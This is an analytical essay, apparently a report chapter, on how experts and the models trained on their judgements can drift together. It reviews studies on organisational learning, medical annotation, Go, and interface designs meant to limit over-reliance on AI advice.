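Disagreement can also help a group improve over time, as the organisational theorist James March showed with a computer simulation. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) describes a simulated organisation with a "code", the rules and accepted beliefs that it teaches its members. The members learn from the code while the code changes to reflect their beliefs.

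In the simulation, reality has 30 features, each of which is either 1 or −1. Each of 50 people starts with a random belief about every feature (1, −1 or no opinion), and the code starts with no opinions. Two learning rates determine what happens in each period:

- Where the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, the person adopts the code's opinion with probability p₁.
- The code learns only from people who are right about more features than it is. If most of them disagree with it about a feature, it changes to their view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where k is the number who disagree minus the number who don't.

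If p₂ is 0.5 and k is 3, for example, the code changes with a probability of 87.5%.

Everyone eventually shares the code's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. When people adopt the code quickly, they reach this point sooner but know less on average. Final knowledge is highest when people are slow to adopt the code (low p₁) and the code is quick to learn from them (high p₂).

The code can improve only by learning from people who disagree with it. Suppose one person is right about a feature and the code is wrong. If p₁ is 0.9, she will probably give up her belief in the next period, perhaps before the code has learned it from her. If p₁ is 0.1, she will keep it for about ten periods on average, unless the code changes first.

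This creates a conflict between what is good for each member and what is good for the organisation. The code is more accurate than the average member, so a person who adopts it quickly usually gains. March found that before everyone agreed, slow learners contributed most of the improvement from varied beliefs while fast learners got most of the benefit, so members have no obvious reason to choose to learn slowly.

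New staff can supply the missing disagreement. They know less than the people they replace, but some of what they know isn't in the code. When members adopted the code quickly, moderate turnover improved it. Turnover mattered even more when reality changed. When each feature of reality had a 2% chance of reversing in every period and there was no turnover, the code became more accurate at first, then less accurate until it was no better than chance. Replacing about a tenth of the members each period prevented this decline.

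That benefit shrinks if the recruits' beliefs are already close to the code. A hospital can't count on young doctors to bring fresh judgement if they learned to read scans with the same model that the department uses.

In a feedback loop between experts and a model, carry-over resembles p₁, and the speed at which retraining incorporates the experts' new judgements resembles p₂. But the simulated code is updated only from people who are more accurate than it is. Developers of an expert-trained model usually can't identify those people, so they fit the model to everyone's labels. Preserving differences among the experts would then preserve knowledge that the model lacks, but the model might not learn it.

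### Adding machine learning to the organisation

*Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (Sturm, 2023) summarises simulations that Sturm and seven colleagues published in 2021. The simulations add machine-learning systems to this kind of organisation. If the systems learned well from the start, the organisation had less need for people to explore new ideas. Such systems could therefore make up for people who adopt accepted beliefs too quickly.

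The simulations also varied how intensively people adjusted the systems. Adjustment mostly helped, but when the systems were already good learners and people were exploring, more adjustment helped up to a point and then made things worse. In a changing environment, the organisation still needed people to explore, and it still had to take in knowledgeable people's beliefs quickly.

The same thesis includes a case study of professional traders at a firm called AllGI, who choose a trading algorithm for each trade. A machine-learning system recommended algorithms based on the results of its own past trades and the traders'. Across 3,797 trades, performance improved after the firm turned on the recommendations, although something else may have changed at the same time.

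The traders used a wider variety of algorithms than the system recommended, and retraining on their trades changed its recommendations. In simple market conditions, the system replaced its most frequent recommendation with another algorithm and added two more. It also began recommending one algorithm more often, even though the traders had chosen something else in 65% of the trades for which the system had recommended that algorithm. The system could do this because its training data included how the trades had performed. An expert-trained model would have had only the traders' choices to learn from, and would probably have learned to recommend that algorithm less.

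Sturm identifies a dilemma in which people and a system gain from sharing what they have learned because they approach problems differently, but become more alike as they share more. The case study doesn't show how quickly this happens, because it did not follow the traders through repeated rounds of retraining.

### The case for less disagreement

Most patients have their scan read by one doctor and never find out if another would have read it differently. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, argue that unwanted variation between professionals' judgements of the same case is a form of error, which they call noise. Noise does harm even when the professionals are right on average, because reading one child's bone age too low doesn't help another child whose bone age was read too high.

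Their argument uses a standard equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a department's radiologists read bone age 3 months too high on average, with a standard deviation of 10 months. Their mean squared error is 9 + 100 = 109. Removing the bias would reduce it to 100, but reducing the standard deviation to 8 months would reduce it to 73. A model that made the radiologists' readings more alike could therefore reduce error more than one that corrected their average.

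Fairness is another argument for reducing disagreement. Patients with the same condition have a claim to the same treatment, as do defendants accused of similar crimes, and it is hard to defend differences that depend on who is on duty. In the model of decisions about life support, the 70-year-old patient was much more likely to get a time-limited trial from the doctors in training than from the senior doctors.

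But if a model leads doctors to treat everyone alike, its errors also affect everyone. A patient who gets a wrong diagnosis from one doctor can sometimes get a right one from another. If both doctors rely on the same model, the second opinion may do little more than repeat the first. This drawback may be acceptable when one doctor is deciding alone, particularly if the model is accurate and second opinions are rare. It is harder to justify for a tumour board, which exists to bring several opinions to one case.

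*Noise* proposes, as one of its main recommendations, collecting independent judgements and then combining them. It doesn't recommend that professionals all consult the same source before they judge. Combining independent judgements costs more, but it reduces the variation that patients experience while keeping the variation that allows errors to cancel out.

Some of the variation among experts may be worth keeping, because it may come from experts noticing different things. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) proposes a way to check. The method is to group patients whom no algorithm of a chosen type can usefully tell apart, then test whether physicians' judgements still predict which of them have the disease. If they do, the physicians' disagreement with the algorithm contains information; otherwise, it is probably noise.

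In one chest X-ray classification task, physicians did no better than the algorithms on average, but their judgement could improve on the algorithms' predictions for nearly 30% of patients. Making the physicians follow an algorithm would therefore have removed useful information about some patients and mostly noise about the rest. Testing whether physicians add useful information requires knowing who really had the disease, so the same test can't be used for decisions that have no agreed correct answer.

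For some decisions, disagreement among doctors may reflect differences in values. If doctors choose differently because families want different things, making the choices uniform would harm the families. If they choose differently because their own values differ, patients have a better claim to consistency, but someone still has to decide whose values to adopt. Training a model on the doctors' choices gives the most weight to what most of them already prefer.

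Showing doctors the share of colleagues who would make each choice could enlarge the majority. Suppose 60% of doctors would operate, and a quarter of those who wouldn't switch to the majority's view each time they see the model's output. If developers retrained the model after every round, it would show 70%, then 78%, then 83%. A new doctor would see an apparently strong consensus, although two fifths of her colleagues had originally disagreed and nobody had learned anything new about the patients.

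## How can improvement be told from drift?

Suppose a radiologist and a model both judge whether X-rays show a fracture. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They are both right on 64% of the X-rays and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 ÷ 68), which is why agreement between independent sources is good evidence.

Now suppose the radiologist adopts the model's answer for a random half of the X-rays and reads the rest alone. She and the model agree on 84% of all the X-rays, but each is still right only 80% of the time. When they agree, they are now right only 86% of the time (72 ÷ 84), so agreement has become more common but less informative. The numbers would be the same if the model had copied half its answers from her.

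Once the model has learned from experts, or experts from the model, growing agreement between them doesn't show that judgement has improved. It doesn't show drift either, since people who learn from a good model also come to agree with it. Five other tests can help: how the experts' judgements compare with later outcomes, what a panel that never saw the model thinks, how experts perform without the model over time, whether their eventual judgements depend on which model they used first, and whether they endorse the change after seeing the reasons for it.

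### Later outcomes

If a radiologist calls a lump harmless and a biopsy then finds cancer, she was wrong, whatever the model's output was. Outcomes like this are the best available way to tell improvement from drift, as long as the decision didn't affect the outcome and the outcome measures what the expert was trying to judge.

The decision often helps produce the outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates tasks in which the decision can change the outcome from tasks in which it can't. One of its examples is a treatment programme that makes patients healthier but raises their medical costs. Anyone who used later costs to measure illness would conclude that the programme made patients sicker.

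That example also shows the gap between what experts mean to judge and what organisations record. A manager wants to know how well someone will do a job, but the file contains a supervisor's review. A bank wants to know who is creditworthy, but it records who defaulted. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this the construct gap. They describe an American healthcare model that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their need for extra care. Black patients often cost less than white patients with similar needs, so the model could rank healthier white patients above sicker black patients.

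The construct gap can make drift look like improvement. If child-protection call workers gradually adopted the criterion of a model that predicts foster care, they would get better at predicting foster care. An evaluation based on foster-care records would show this as improvement, even if the workers had begun to overlook children whose families needed help at home.

Using several outcomes makes this mistake less likely. De-Arteaga and colleagues had two that their models had never used: whether the social worker who visited substantiated the allegations, and whether the agency offered the family services. A model trained on call workers' decisions was much better than one trained on foster-care placements at identifying substantiated cases and families offered services, but much worse at identifying placements. Which model was more accurate therefore depended on the outcome. All three outcomes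 were missing for families that nobody had visited, and the researchers note that such additional outcomes are rarely available.

### Is consistency among experts still informative?

To narrow the construct gap, De-Arteaga and colleagues used call workers' decisions as labels where these seemed consistent. Only one worker had decided each call, so the researchers couldn't compare different workers' decisions on the same call. Instead, they trained a model to predict the workers' decisions and looked for calls where its predictions had at least 95% confidence.

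The model's confidence alone wasn't enough to show that a decision was consistent across workers, because workers on different shifts get different kinds of calls. If one worker takes most of the weekend calls, the model might have learned only her habits. The researchers therefore used influence functions, which estimate how much a prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted for slightly more. They treated a decision as consistent only if the prediction didn't depend on just a few workers.

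They also tested the method on emergency-department records with simulated experts. When the experts were reliable about some patients and guessed about others, the method raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.86. It still helped slightly when half the experts wrongly turned away every woman. But when all of them did, the AUC fell to 0.60, because the method treated their shared prejudice as knowledge.

The researchers used 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county had a risk model, so the workers' consistency couldn't have come from one. But a deployed model could make experts alike in a similar way. Suppose workers on their own would send someone to visit 70% of families of a certain kind. After deployment, these families get high risk scores, and workers who would have decided against a visit change their minds 85% of the time. The visit rate rises to 95.5%, which is high enough to count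 as consistent.

The check on individual workers wouldn't catch this, because the score influences all of them. If developers used the new decisions as labels, they would also bring back the problem they were trying to solve, since the "expert knowledge" would now partly come from a model that predicts foster care.

Consistent decisions would still be informative after deployment if they went against the model. For example, if workers regularly sent someone to visit families with low scores, the scores could hardly be the reason. But when experts consistently agree with the model, we can't tell from their decisions alone whether they would have decided the same way without it.

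### A panel that never saw the model

Where outcomes are missing or misleading, an organisation can ask other experts to judge the same cases without seeing the model's output. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on who sets the standard.

Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students with no medical training judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with an AI classifier and once without, 28 days apart. About half used the classifier in the first session and the rest in the second. When they had the classifier, they gave their own answer first, then saw its answer, its confidence and a heat map of the image before making a final decision.

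The X-rays came from a public repository, and the classifier had been trained on the repository's labels for other images. The labels were expert grades on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, with 0 counted as healthy and 2 to 4 as arthritic. The researchers left out images graded 1, the borderline grade. They also chose the 50 images so that the classifier's answers matched the labels on only 35, which gave the students some wrong answers to reject.

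The classifier raised the students' accuracy, measured against the repository's labels, from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. A radiologist and two residents then graded the images independently, without seeing the repository's labels, the classifier's output or the students' answers, and settled their disagreements in a meeting. They graded 23 of the 50 images as borderline. On the 27 clear images, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant.

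The table shows the results for different sets of images and labels. The odds ratio is the odds of a correct answer with the classifier divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no effect.

| Images | Source of the correct answers | Odds ratio | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Repository | 1.23 | Yes |
| 27 clear images | Panel | 1.16 | No |
| 27 clear images | Repository | 1.14 | No |
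| 23 borderline images | Repository | 1.37 | Yes |
| All 50, borderline counted as healthy | Panel | 1.02 | No |
| All 50, borderline counted as arthritic | Panel | 1.11 | No |

On the clear images, the repository's labels and the panel's labels gave almost the same result. The gain therefore shrank mainly because the panel's standard left out the borderline images, rather than because the panel corrected the repository's labels. After seeing the classifier's output, the students changed 116 answers on the borderline images to match the repository and only 26 the other way. They had moved towards the repository's way of labelling these images, and the panel couldn't say whether that way was right.

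The classifier agreed with the repository's label on 61% of the images where the panel's grade conflicted with that label, compared with 82% of the other images. These results don't support the idea that the classifier had learned the repository's mistakes and got credit for repeating them. But the researchers set the number of classifier errors when they chose the images, so the study can't show how common shared mistakes are in general.

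The study also leaves open the possibility that the classifier was useful. Of the 27 clear images, 21 were arthritic, so a student who always answered "arthritic" would have scored 77.8%, about the same as the students did on their own. A measure that corrects for this imbalance rose from 76.4% to 81.0%. Immediately after seeing the classifier's output, students changed 61 answers on the clear images from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, a small but statistically significant gain.

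The panel was also a weak benchmark. Before the meeting, its members' agreement on the exact grade was not far above chance (a kappa of 0.18). They also tended to grade higher than the repository's readers, so the two groups may have had different standards. Baltay and colleagues therefore conclude only that the apparent benefit depended on which group of experts defined the right answer, not that the panel was right and the repository wrong. Repeating the study with clinicians would be worthwhile, because high-school students can't stand in for them.

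Even a reliable panel can miss errors if it doesn't see the right cases. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) examines a test of how well language models calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. An older model, GPT-4, had helped produce the official answers. The researchers had a newer model recalculate them, then gave physicians 50 cases in which the two sets of answers differed most. The physicians' answers agreed with 20% of the official ones and 74% of the new ones.

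These percentages cover only the most disputed cases, and only one physician reviewed each. Choosing disputed cases saves physicians' time, but it can't reveal mistakes that both models made. A hospital would have the same problem if it asked a panel to review only the cases where its doctors disagreed with the model. After years of mutual influence, the most important errors may be those the doctors and the model share, so the panel also needs to review a random sample of cases where they agree.

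The panel should also have the information that experts use in practice. According to Warwick Business School's *An image of AI*, the labels behind the AI tools that Lebovitz and colleagues studied didn't reflect how experts made decisions in real life. Finally, as a model spreads through a profession, it will become harder to find panel members whose judgement it hasn't influenced.

### Performance without the model

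Testing experts on new cases without the model can show what they have carried over from it. To show whether the change is an improvement, the test also needs an independent standard to judge their answers against.

Go has the longest record of this kind, because professionals choose their own moves during games. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They scored the moves with KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. For each position, they compared the chance of winning after KataGo's preferred move with the chance after the move the player made:

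decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the player's move scores 97. Average move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat the world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other superhuman programs appeared over the following year.

Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. The researchers identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their records. Before AlphaGo, these moves scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.1 points.

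The evidence suggests that players learned something general rather than just memorising the programs' moves. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose in moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a sequence that nobody has seen before, and in players' replies when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

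The measure of quality is the difficult part, because an AI program scored players who had been learning from AI programs. If these programs overrate the same kinds of moves, players who learned to favour those moves would score higher without playing any better. The memorisation tests don't rule this out, because a player who had learned which kinds of moves the programs generally favour would also find moves that KataGo rated highly but didn't rank first.

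This is less of a problem in Go than it would be in medicine. The rules of Go determine who wins, and KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its preferences have been tested independently of expert opinion. It also plays better than the people whose moves it scores. The improvement is therefore probably real, though it may be smaller in practice than it looks, since KataGo could exploit an advantage that a human player would waste.

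The players' results can't show whether the profession improved or merely drifted, because every game has one winner and one loser, so the profession as a whole always wins half its games. The study also had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs. The timing makes the programs the most likely cause of the change, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs made players more adventurous and whether this is why their decisions improved.

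Bone age assessment has no outcome comparable to winning the game. If a hospital copied this method and used its bone-age model to score radiologists who had been working with that model, their scores would rise as they adopted its standard, whether or not the standard was good.

Testing experts without the model can misrepresent the care patients receive. An expert who has lost some skill may still make better decisions with the model than she did before using it. Her unassisted performance shows how well she would decide if the model failed or became unavailable, and how much she could help correct its errors.

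### Starting from a different model

If experts and a model reach the right answer by learning from the cases, their answer shouldn't depend on which model the hospital installed first. A hospital group could test this by randomly assigning different models to its departments, retraining each model on its own department's decisions, and later asking all the experts to judge the same new cases without assistance. If the departments reached different judgements, at most one could be right, and the differences would show how much the first models still influenced the experts.

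Theory gives some reason to expect the first model's influence to disappear. Under the conditions in *Performative Prediction*, retraining approaches the same stable point from any starting model, as *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) also describes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the main condition as ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the error curve bends, and β how abruptly its slope can change.

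These results assume that the data depend only on the current model. With carry-over, the data also depend on earlier models, because those models have changed the experts. In the linear illustration of retraining, a first model at 60 moved the experts from 50 to 52, and one at 40 would have moved them to 48. In either case, the department would look stable to its own staff.

The departments could reach the same end point and still be wrong. If both developers had trained their models on radiologists who used the same atlas, both departments could adopt its errors. The test works best when the first models make different mistakes but have similar overall accuracy. Similar accuracy also avoids knowingly giving one group of patients a worse model.

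Nobody seems to have run this test with working experts. It would take years and need enough departments to separate the effect of the first model from ordinary differences between departments.

### When no outcome can settle the question

Outcomes can't show whether doctors were right to withdraw or continue a patient's life support. If they withdraw it, the patient dies, and nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. If they continue it and the patient survives with a severe disability, whether that was the right choice depends on what the patient values.

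Outcomes can still test the factual part of the decision, such as whether doctors correctly predict how severe a patient's disability will be. But the BAIT life-support model estimates from doctors' choices how much weight they give to age and future disability, and outcomes can't show how much weight those factors should get.

The other tests have similar limits here. A blinded panel would show what its members value. Doctors' unassisted choices could show that their values have changed, and comparing hospitals that started with different models could show that the models caused the change. But a change in values isn't necessarily bad, even if a model caused it. Doctors may have realised that they were giving too little weight to what patients wanted.

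The remaining question is whether the doctors would endorse the change. A hospital could show a doctor how her choices had shifted, give her the best arguments for and against her new position, and ask whether she stood by it. The percentage of colleagues who agree with her wouldn't be enough without their reasons.

This process aims at what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's moral principles and her judgements about particular cases fit together. John Rawls made the idea famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as a formal version of the way moral and political philosophers normally work.

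The process starts with what Rawls called considered judgements. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, describes these as judgements that people make in ideal circumstances and without errors, so a decision made in panic wouldn't count. The person then looks for principles that explain her considered judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever seems less likely to be true, and keeps going until they fit.

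If she considers only her own principles and judgements, the result is a narrow equilibrium. To reach a wide one, she must also consider rival moral views and the arguments for them. Norman Daniels developed the wide version and emphasised background theories, such as theories of what a person is or what role morality plays in society.

On this view, some convergence would count as learning. Suppose an intensivist has never given much thought to whether patients would accept a future disability. He sees from the model's weights that his colleagues care about this a lot, and he asks them why. Their arguments persuade him, and he realises he already believes patients should decide such things for themselves. He now agrees with the model more often, but he can explain why, and the change has made his beliefs more coherent.

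Another doctor might notice from the same weights how heavily age counts. She might decide that age matters only as a rough guide to a patient's chances, which other criteria already cover, and give it less weight. She would have learned just as much, even though she moved away from the model. A third doctor might start choosing the majority's option without being able to say why, then return to her earlier view once someone points this out. Her change would be drift, even though it made her agree with her colleagues.

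### Can a model shape the intuitions used to test it?

The main difficulty is that the doctor's considered judgements may not be independent of the model. Suppose she has spent five years looking at a display in which old age counts strongly towards withdrawing life support. Withdrawing it from an 85-year-old may now feel right to her. When she checks the model's weights against her intuitions, the two will match, because the model helped to form her intuitions.

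Rawls's conditions don't exclude such judgements. They are meant to remove the effects of haste, fear and self-interest, but this doctor may be calm, confident and impartial. Philosophers disagree about whether coherence among a person's beliefs justifies them, and critics have warned that people could settle on a stable but bad set of norms. Retraining can likewise lead a model and its experts to settle on judgements that are stable but wrong.

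One reply is that all moral intuitions have a source. Doctors get theirs from parents, teachers and colleagues, and nobody thinks this makes the intuitions worthless. The life-support model's weights also came from doctors, so its influence is partly the indirect influence of colleagues.

But a young doctor can ask a senior colleague to explain her reasons, which isn't possible with a model that shows only a percentage. Colleagues also disagree with one another, which gives the young doctor a reason to think, whereas the model shows everyone in the department the same figure. If the model makes doctors' judgements more uniform, they lose some of the disagreement that would have prompted them to reflect.

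Wide reflective equilibrium can partly answer the objection, because it requires people to take rival views seriously. The doctor could compare her current choices with those she made before the model arrived, or discuss them with doctors at a hospital that never used it. Patients' families could also tell her where they think her priorities are wrong. This gives her some intuitions that the model didn't shape, though none that are free of outside influence.

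She would also need to know how much the model had changed her. The hospital would have to measure the change and show it to her rather than rely on her own account, since people can misjudge a model's influence on them, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did. If she still stands by her new view after learning where it came from, that is better evidence of improvement than if she had never noticed the change.

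Doctors' acceptance of a change still doesn't prove that the change is an improvement. According to *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, *A Theory of Justice* treats reflective equilibrium as partly psychological, while Daniels's account is deliberately not psychological. A hospital can observe only the psychological part, whether its doctors come to accept a change. Whether they are justified in accepting it is a moral question that the hospital can't answer with its data.

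Suppose doctors at two hospitals start with similar values and use different models for several years. After they meet and hear each other's reasons, each group still prefers its own way of deciding. Both ways may be reasonable, in which case families should have more say in which one applies to them, or each group may be defending whatever its model taught it. The doctors would endorse their own way in either case, so their endorsement can't show which explanation is right.

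## What keeps experts and model from drifting together?

A hospital can weaken the feedback loop at two points. It can change how it presents the model's output to experts, which affects how far they follow it (w) and how much of it they carry over into their own judgement (c). It can also change which judgements developers use to train the next version. Researchers have tested several ways of presenting advice, mostly on lay people. There is much less evidence about the choice of training labels, though simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of its effect.

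### Deciding before the advice appears

A system can require experts to record a judgement before they see its output. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, an interruption meant to make people think a problem through instead of taking a shortcut.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports a test of three such interruptions on 199 American adults recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, programmed to be right 75% of the time, suggested answers and explained them. Some participants saw the suggestions immediately, while others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

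When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With an interruption, participants followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so the interruptions restored less than half of the lost accuracy.

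Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 57% with an interruption and 56% without. These averages imply that interrupted participants did about five points worse when the AI was right, which cancelled most of their gain when it was wrong.

The interruptions also made the system seem more complicated. They clearly improved complete answers (the ingredient and its replacement) only among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and these people liked the interruptions least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in earlier research, where the designs that best reduced over-reliance often frustrated users. Doctors may stop using a system that annoys them, or click through the interruptions without thinking.

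Deciding first has also done fairly well in other tasks. In a legal task from *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people were more accurate when they judged before seeing incorrect AI support than when they saw it first. When the support was correct, seeing it first seemed to help in one experiment, but the difference was not significant in a larger one. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared veterinary radiologists who had AI assistance from the start with others who first made a provisional decision. Those who decided first took no longer, but they found the AI's advice less useful.

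For retraining, having experts decide before they see the model's output is better than making them wait for it or click a button to see it, because it leaves a record of what they thought beforehand. Developers can train on that record without withholding advice from any patient's doctor.

### Advising only on some cases

A system could also stay silent when its advice is unlikely to help. Noti and Chen (2022) tested this in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* with 1,096 lay people recruited online. Each participant predicted how likely each of 50 criminal defendants was to break the terms of their pretrial release. The risk model was trained on the outcomes of 47,141 defendants whom courts had released.

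Participants always made their own prediction first. In the selective group, the system then showed the risk score only if a second model estimated that the score was likely to be more accurate than the participant's prediction. The researchers had trained this second model on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average squared error, so a perfect predictor would score 1. False negatives are defendants who broke the terms but whom participants had rated as low risk.

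| When participants saw the score | Accuracy | Weight on the score when shown | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – | 36% |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.32 | 42% |
| On random cases | 0.755 | 0.77 | 44% |
| When it was likely to help | 0.781 | 0.81 | 51% |

Selective advice produced more accurate predictions than constant advice and changed people's own judgement less. Participants who always saw the model's score had to make a first prediction before seeing it, yet their first predictions were still the closest to the model's. They almost stopped predicting a risk of zero, which the model never predicted. This lost something useful, because people without advice predicted zero 10.5% of the time and were more accurate than usual when they did. The selective group still predicted zero 11.0% of the time.

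Selective advice may protect experts' judgement but do little to protect the training labels. The selective group saw the score in 37% of cases and gave it a weight of 0.81 in those cases. That averages to about 0.30 over all cases, almost the same as the 0.32 for people who always saw the score. If people and the model disagreed more in the cases where the system gave advice, the scores would have influenced the final predictions even more than this average suggests.

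People seem to give advice more weight when they get less of it. Among participants who saw scores on random cases, those who happened to see fewer scores gave each one more weight. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) proposes that withholding some advice spares people the effort of reconciling it with their own view, which would make those who consider themselves experts more willing to accept the rest. If so, selective advice could increase w among the people whose labels developers value most.

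In the experiment, false negatives rose from 42% with constant advice to 51% with selective advice, while false positives fell from 38% to 23%. In a hospital, this could mean more missed disease and fewer unnecessary tests. The method also requires outcome data to learn when the model is more accurate than the expert, so it can't be used in this form for decisions about life support. And a doctor who receives no advice may assume that the model's prediction matches her judgement.

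### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) tested whether warnings could prevent people from inheriting an AI's errors. Vicente and Matute used the tissue-sample task from their earlier experiments, again with a simulated AI that got one type of sample wrong every time and was then switched off. None of the participants were practising experts.

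The first experiment involved 175 university students. The researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and another that 80% were correct. They gave a third group no information about the AI's accuracy.

In the second experiment, 98 of the 198 participants read only that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. The other 100 also read that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but never had access to the AI.

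The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are approximate because they average two versions of the task.

| Experiment | Group | With the AI | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Told that 20% were wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First | Told that 80% were correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | Told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
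| Second | Warned | 17% | 14% |
| Second | Not warned | 30% | 28% |
| Third | Warned | 32% | 15% |
| Third | Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Third | Warned, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The second experiment is the best evidence that warnings work, because the warned group made significantly fewer errors over the whole task. In the first experiment, the groups differed significantly only in the second half of the AI phase, when students told about the 20% error rate did better than those told nothing. In the third, the warning made little difference while the AI was on.

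Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning reduced carry-over. After the AI was removed, unwarned participants made significantly more errors than people who had never had it, while warned participants did not. But the direct difference between warned and unwarned participants was not significant, which weakens their argument.

The error rates imply a carry-over of about 0.10 with the warning and 0.19 without it. Halving carry-over with one sentence of text would be a large benefit, and carry-over was lower with the warning in all three experiments. But the third experiment's results are also consistent with the warning having no effect.

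Warnings also helped less in uncertain cases. When samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, neither the 20% message in the first experiment nor the general warning in the second significantly changed how often people classified them in the direction of the AI's error. Doctors most need independent judgement in ambiguous cases like these.

Warnings could make people distrust good advice. Vicente and Matute cite research by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model if it came with a warning about bias. The tissue experiments could hardly have detected this problem, since most of the samples that the AI labelled correctly were so easy that people rarely got them wrong.

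The participants also read the warning just before a task that took about 15 minutes. A doctor who sees the same message every morning may soon stop noticing it. Letting doctors practise on cases where the model fails might work better. In the Frankfurt experiment on discontinued support, people who happened to see the model fail on their first decision seemed to learn more than the model's other users.

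### Showing experts their own errors

In *Debiasing judgmental decisions by providing individual error pattern feedback*, Balla and Setzer tested a system that looks for patterns in a person's past errors and leaves the person to correct them. It makes no recommendation about the case at hand.

In the main experiment, 97 students estimated the populations of countries, the lengths of rivers and the heights of mountains. After 15 questions, 51 of them saw the correct answers and their own average percentage error, while the others saw a blank page. All then answered 15 new questions. Someone whose estimates had been 50% too high on average could correct for this by multiplying each new estimate by two thirds, or could adjust only the population estimates.

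The average error moved in the right direction for 82.4% of students who got feedback and 54.3% of those who didn't. Accuracy improved for 64.7% of students with feedback and 52.2% of those without, but this difference was not significant, partly because some students had corrected too much. In a second experiment with 61 people and different questions, accuracy improved for 75.0% with feedback and 44.8% without, a significant difference.

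Correcting the answers automatically worked less well. When the researchers adjusted the comparison group's later answers by each student's average error, accuracy improved for only 26.1% of those students. People could use what they knew about their own strengths, which the formula left out.

This approach suits the feedback problem because it gives people no recommendation to copy and moves them towards the correct answers. But it only works if someone knows the correct answers. If a hospital had no outcomes and used its model's bone-age readings as the correct answers, it would be training its radiologists to imitate the model. The approach also needs many past cases, since Balla and Setzer warn that one or two extreme errors among 15 answers could reverse the apparent direction of someone's bias.

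### Choosing labels for the next version

Developers need to know which labels the model influenced before they can keep that influence out of the training data. A hospital could store the expert's initial judgement, the model's version and output, whether the expert saw that output, and the final judgement. This takes little effort if the software records it automatically. A note that the expert worked "without AI" may not be enough to show that the model had no influence on the label.

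*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists could choose whether to read each examination in an AI-supported viewer, but the AI's initial classification was already visible in their worklist. Some read all the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI-supported viewer, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because annotations didn't display properly across different viewers when colleagues met to discuss a case.

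The readings from the other software would have been flawed as unassisted labels, because the radiologists had already seen the AI's classification and the sample contained too many suspicious examinations. A developer could avoid both problems by choosing the unassisted cases at random and hiding every trace of the AI's output in those cases.

The linear illustration of retraining shows how much this could help. The experts start at 50 and the model at 60, and carry-over is 0.1. Training on assisted judgements, with a weight on advice of 0.6, brings both to 52. If developers train only on unassisted judgements, each new model simply equals the experts' current judgement:

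new m = e

new e = 0.9e + 0.1m

| Round | Experts alone (e) | Model (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 60 |
| 1 | 51 | 50 |
| 2 | 50.9 | 51 |
| 3 | 50.91 | 50.9 |
| Limit | 50.91 | 50.91 |

The limit is (0.1 × 60 + 50) ÷ 1.1, or about 50.9. Unassisted labels therefore remove more than half of the shift, but they don't restore 50, because the first model has already moved the experts themselves to 51 by the end of the first round. To get back to 50, developers would need judgements from before the model arrived or from experts who had never used it. If the truth is 60, the shift was an improvement, and unassisted labels remove more than half of it.

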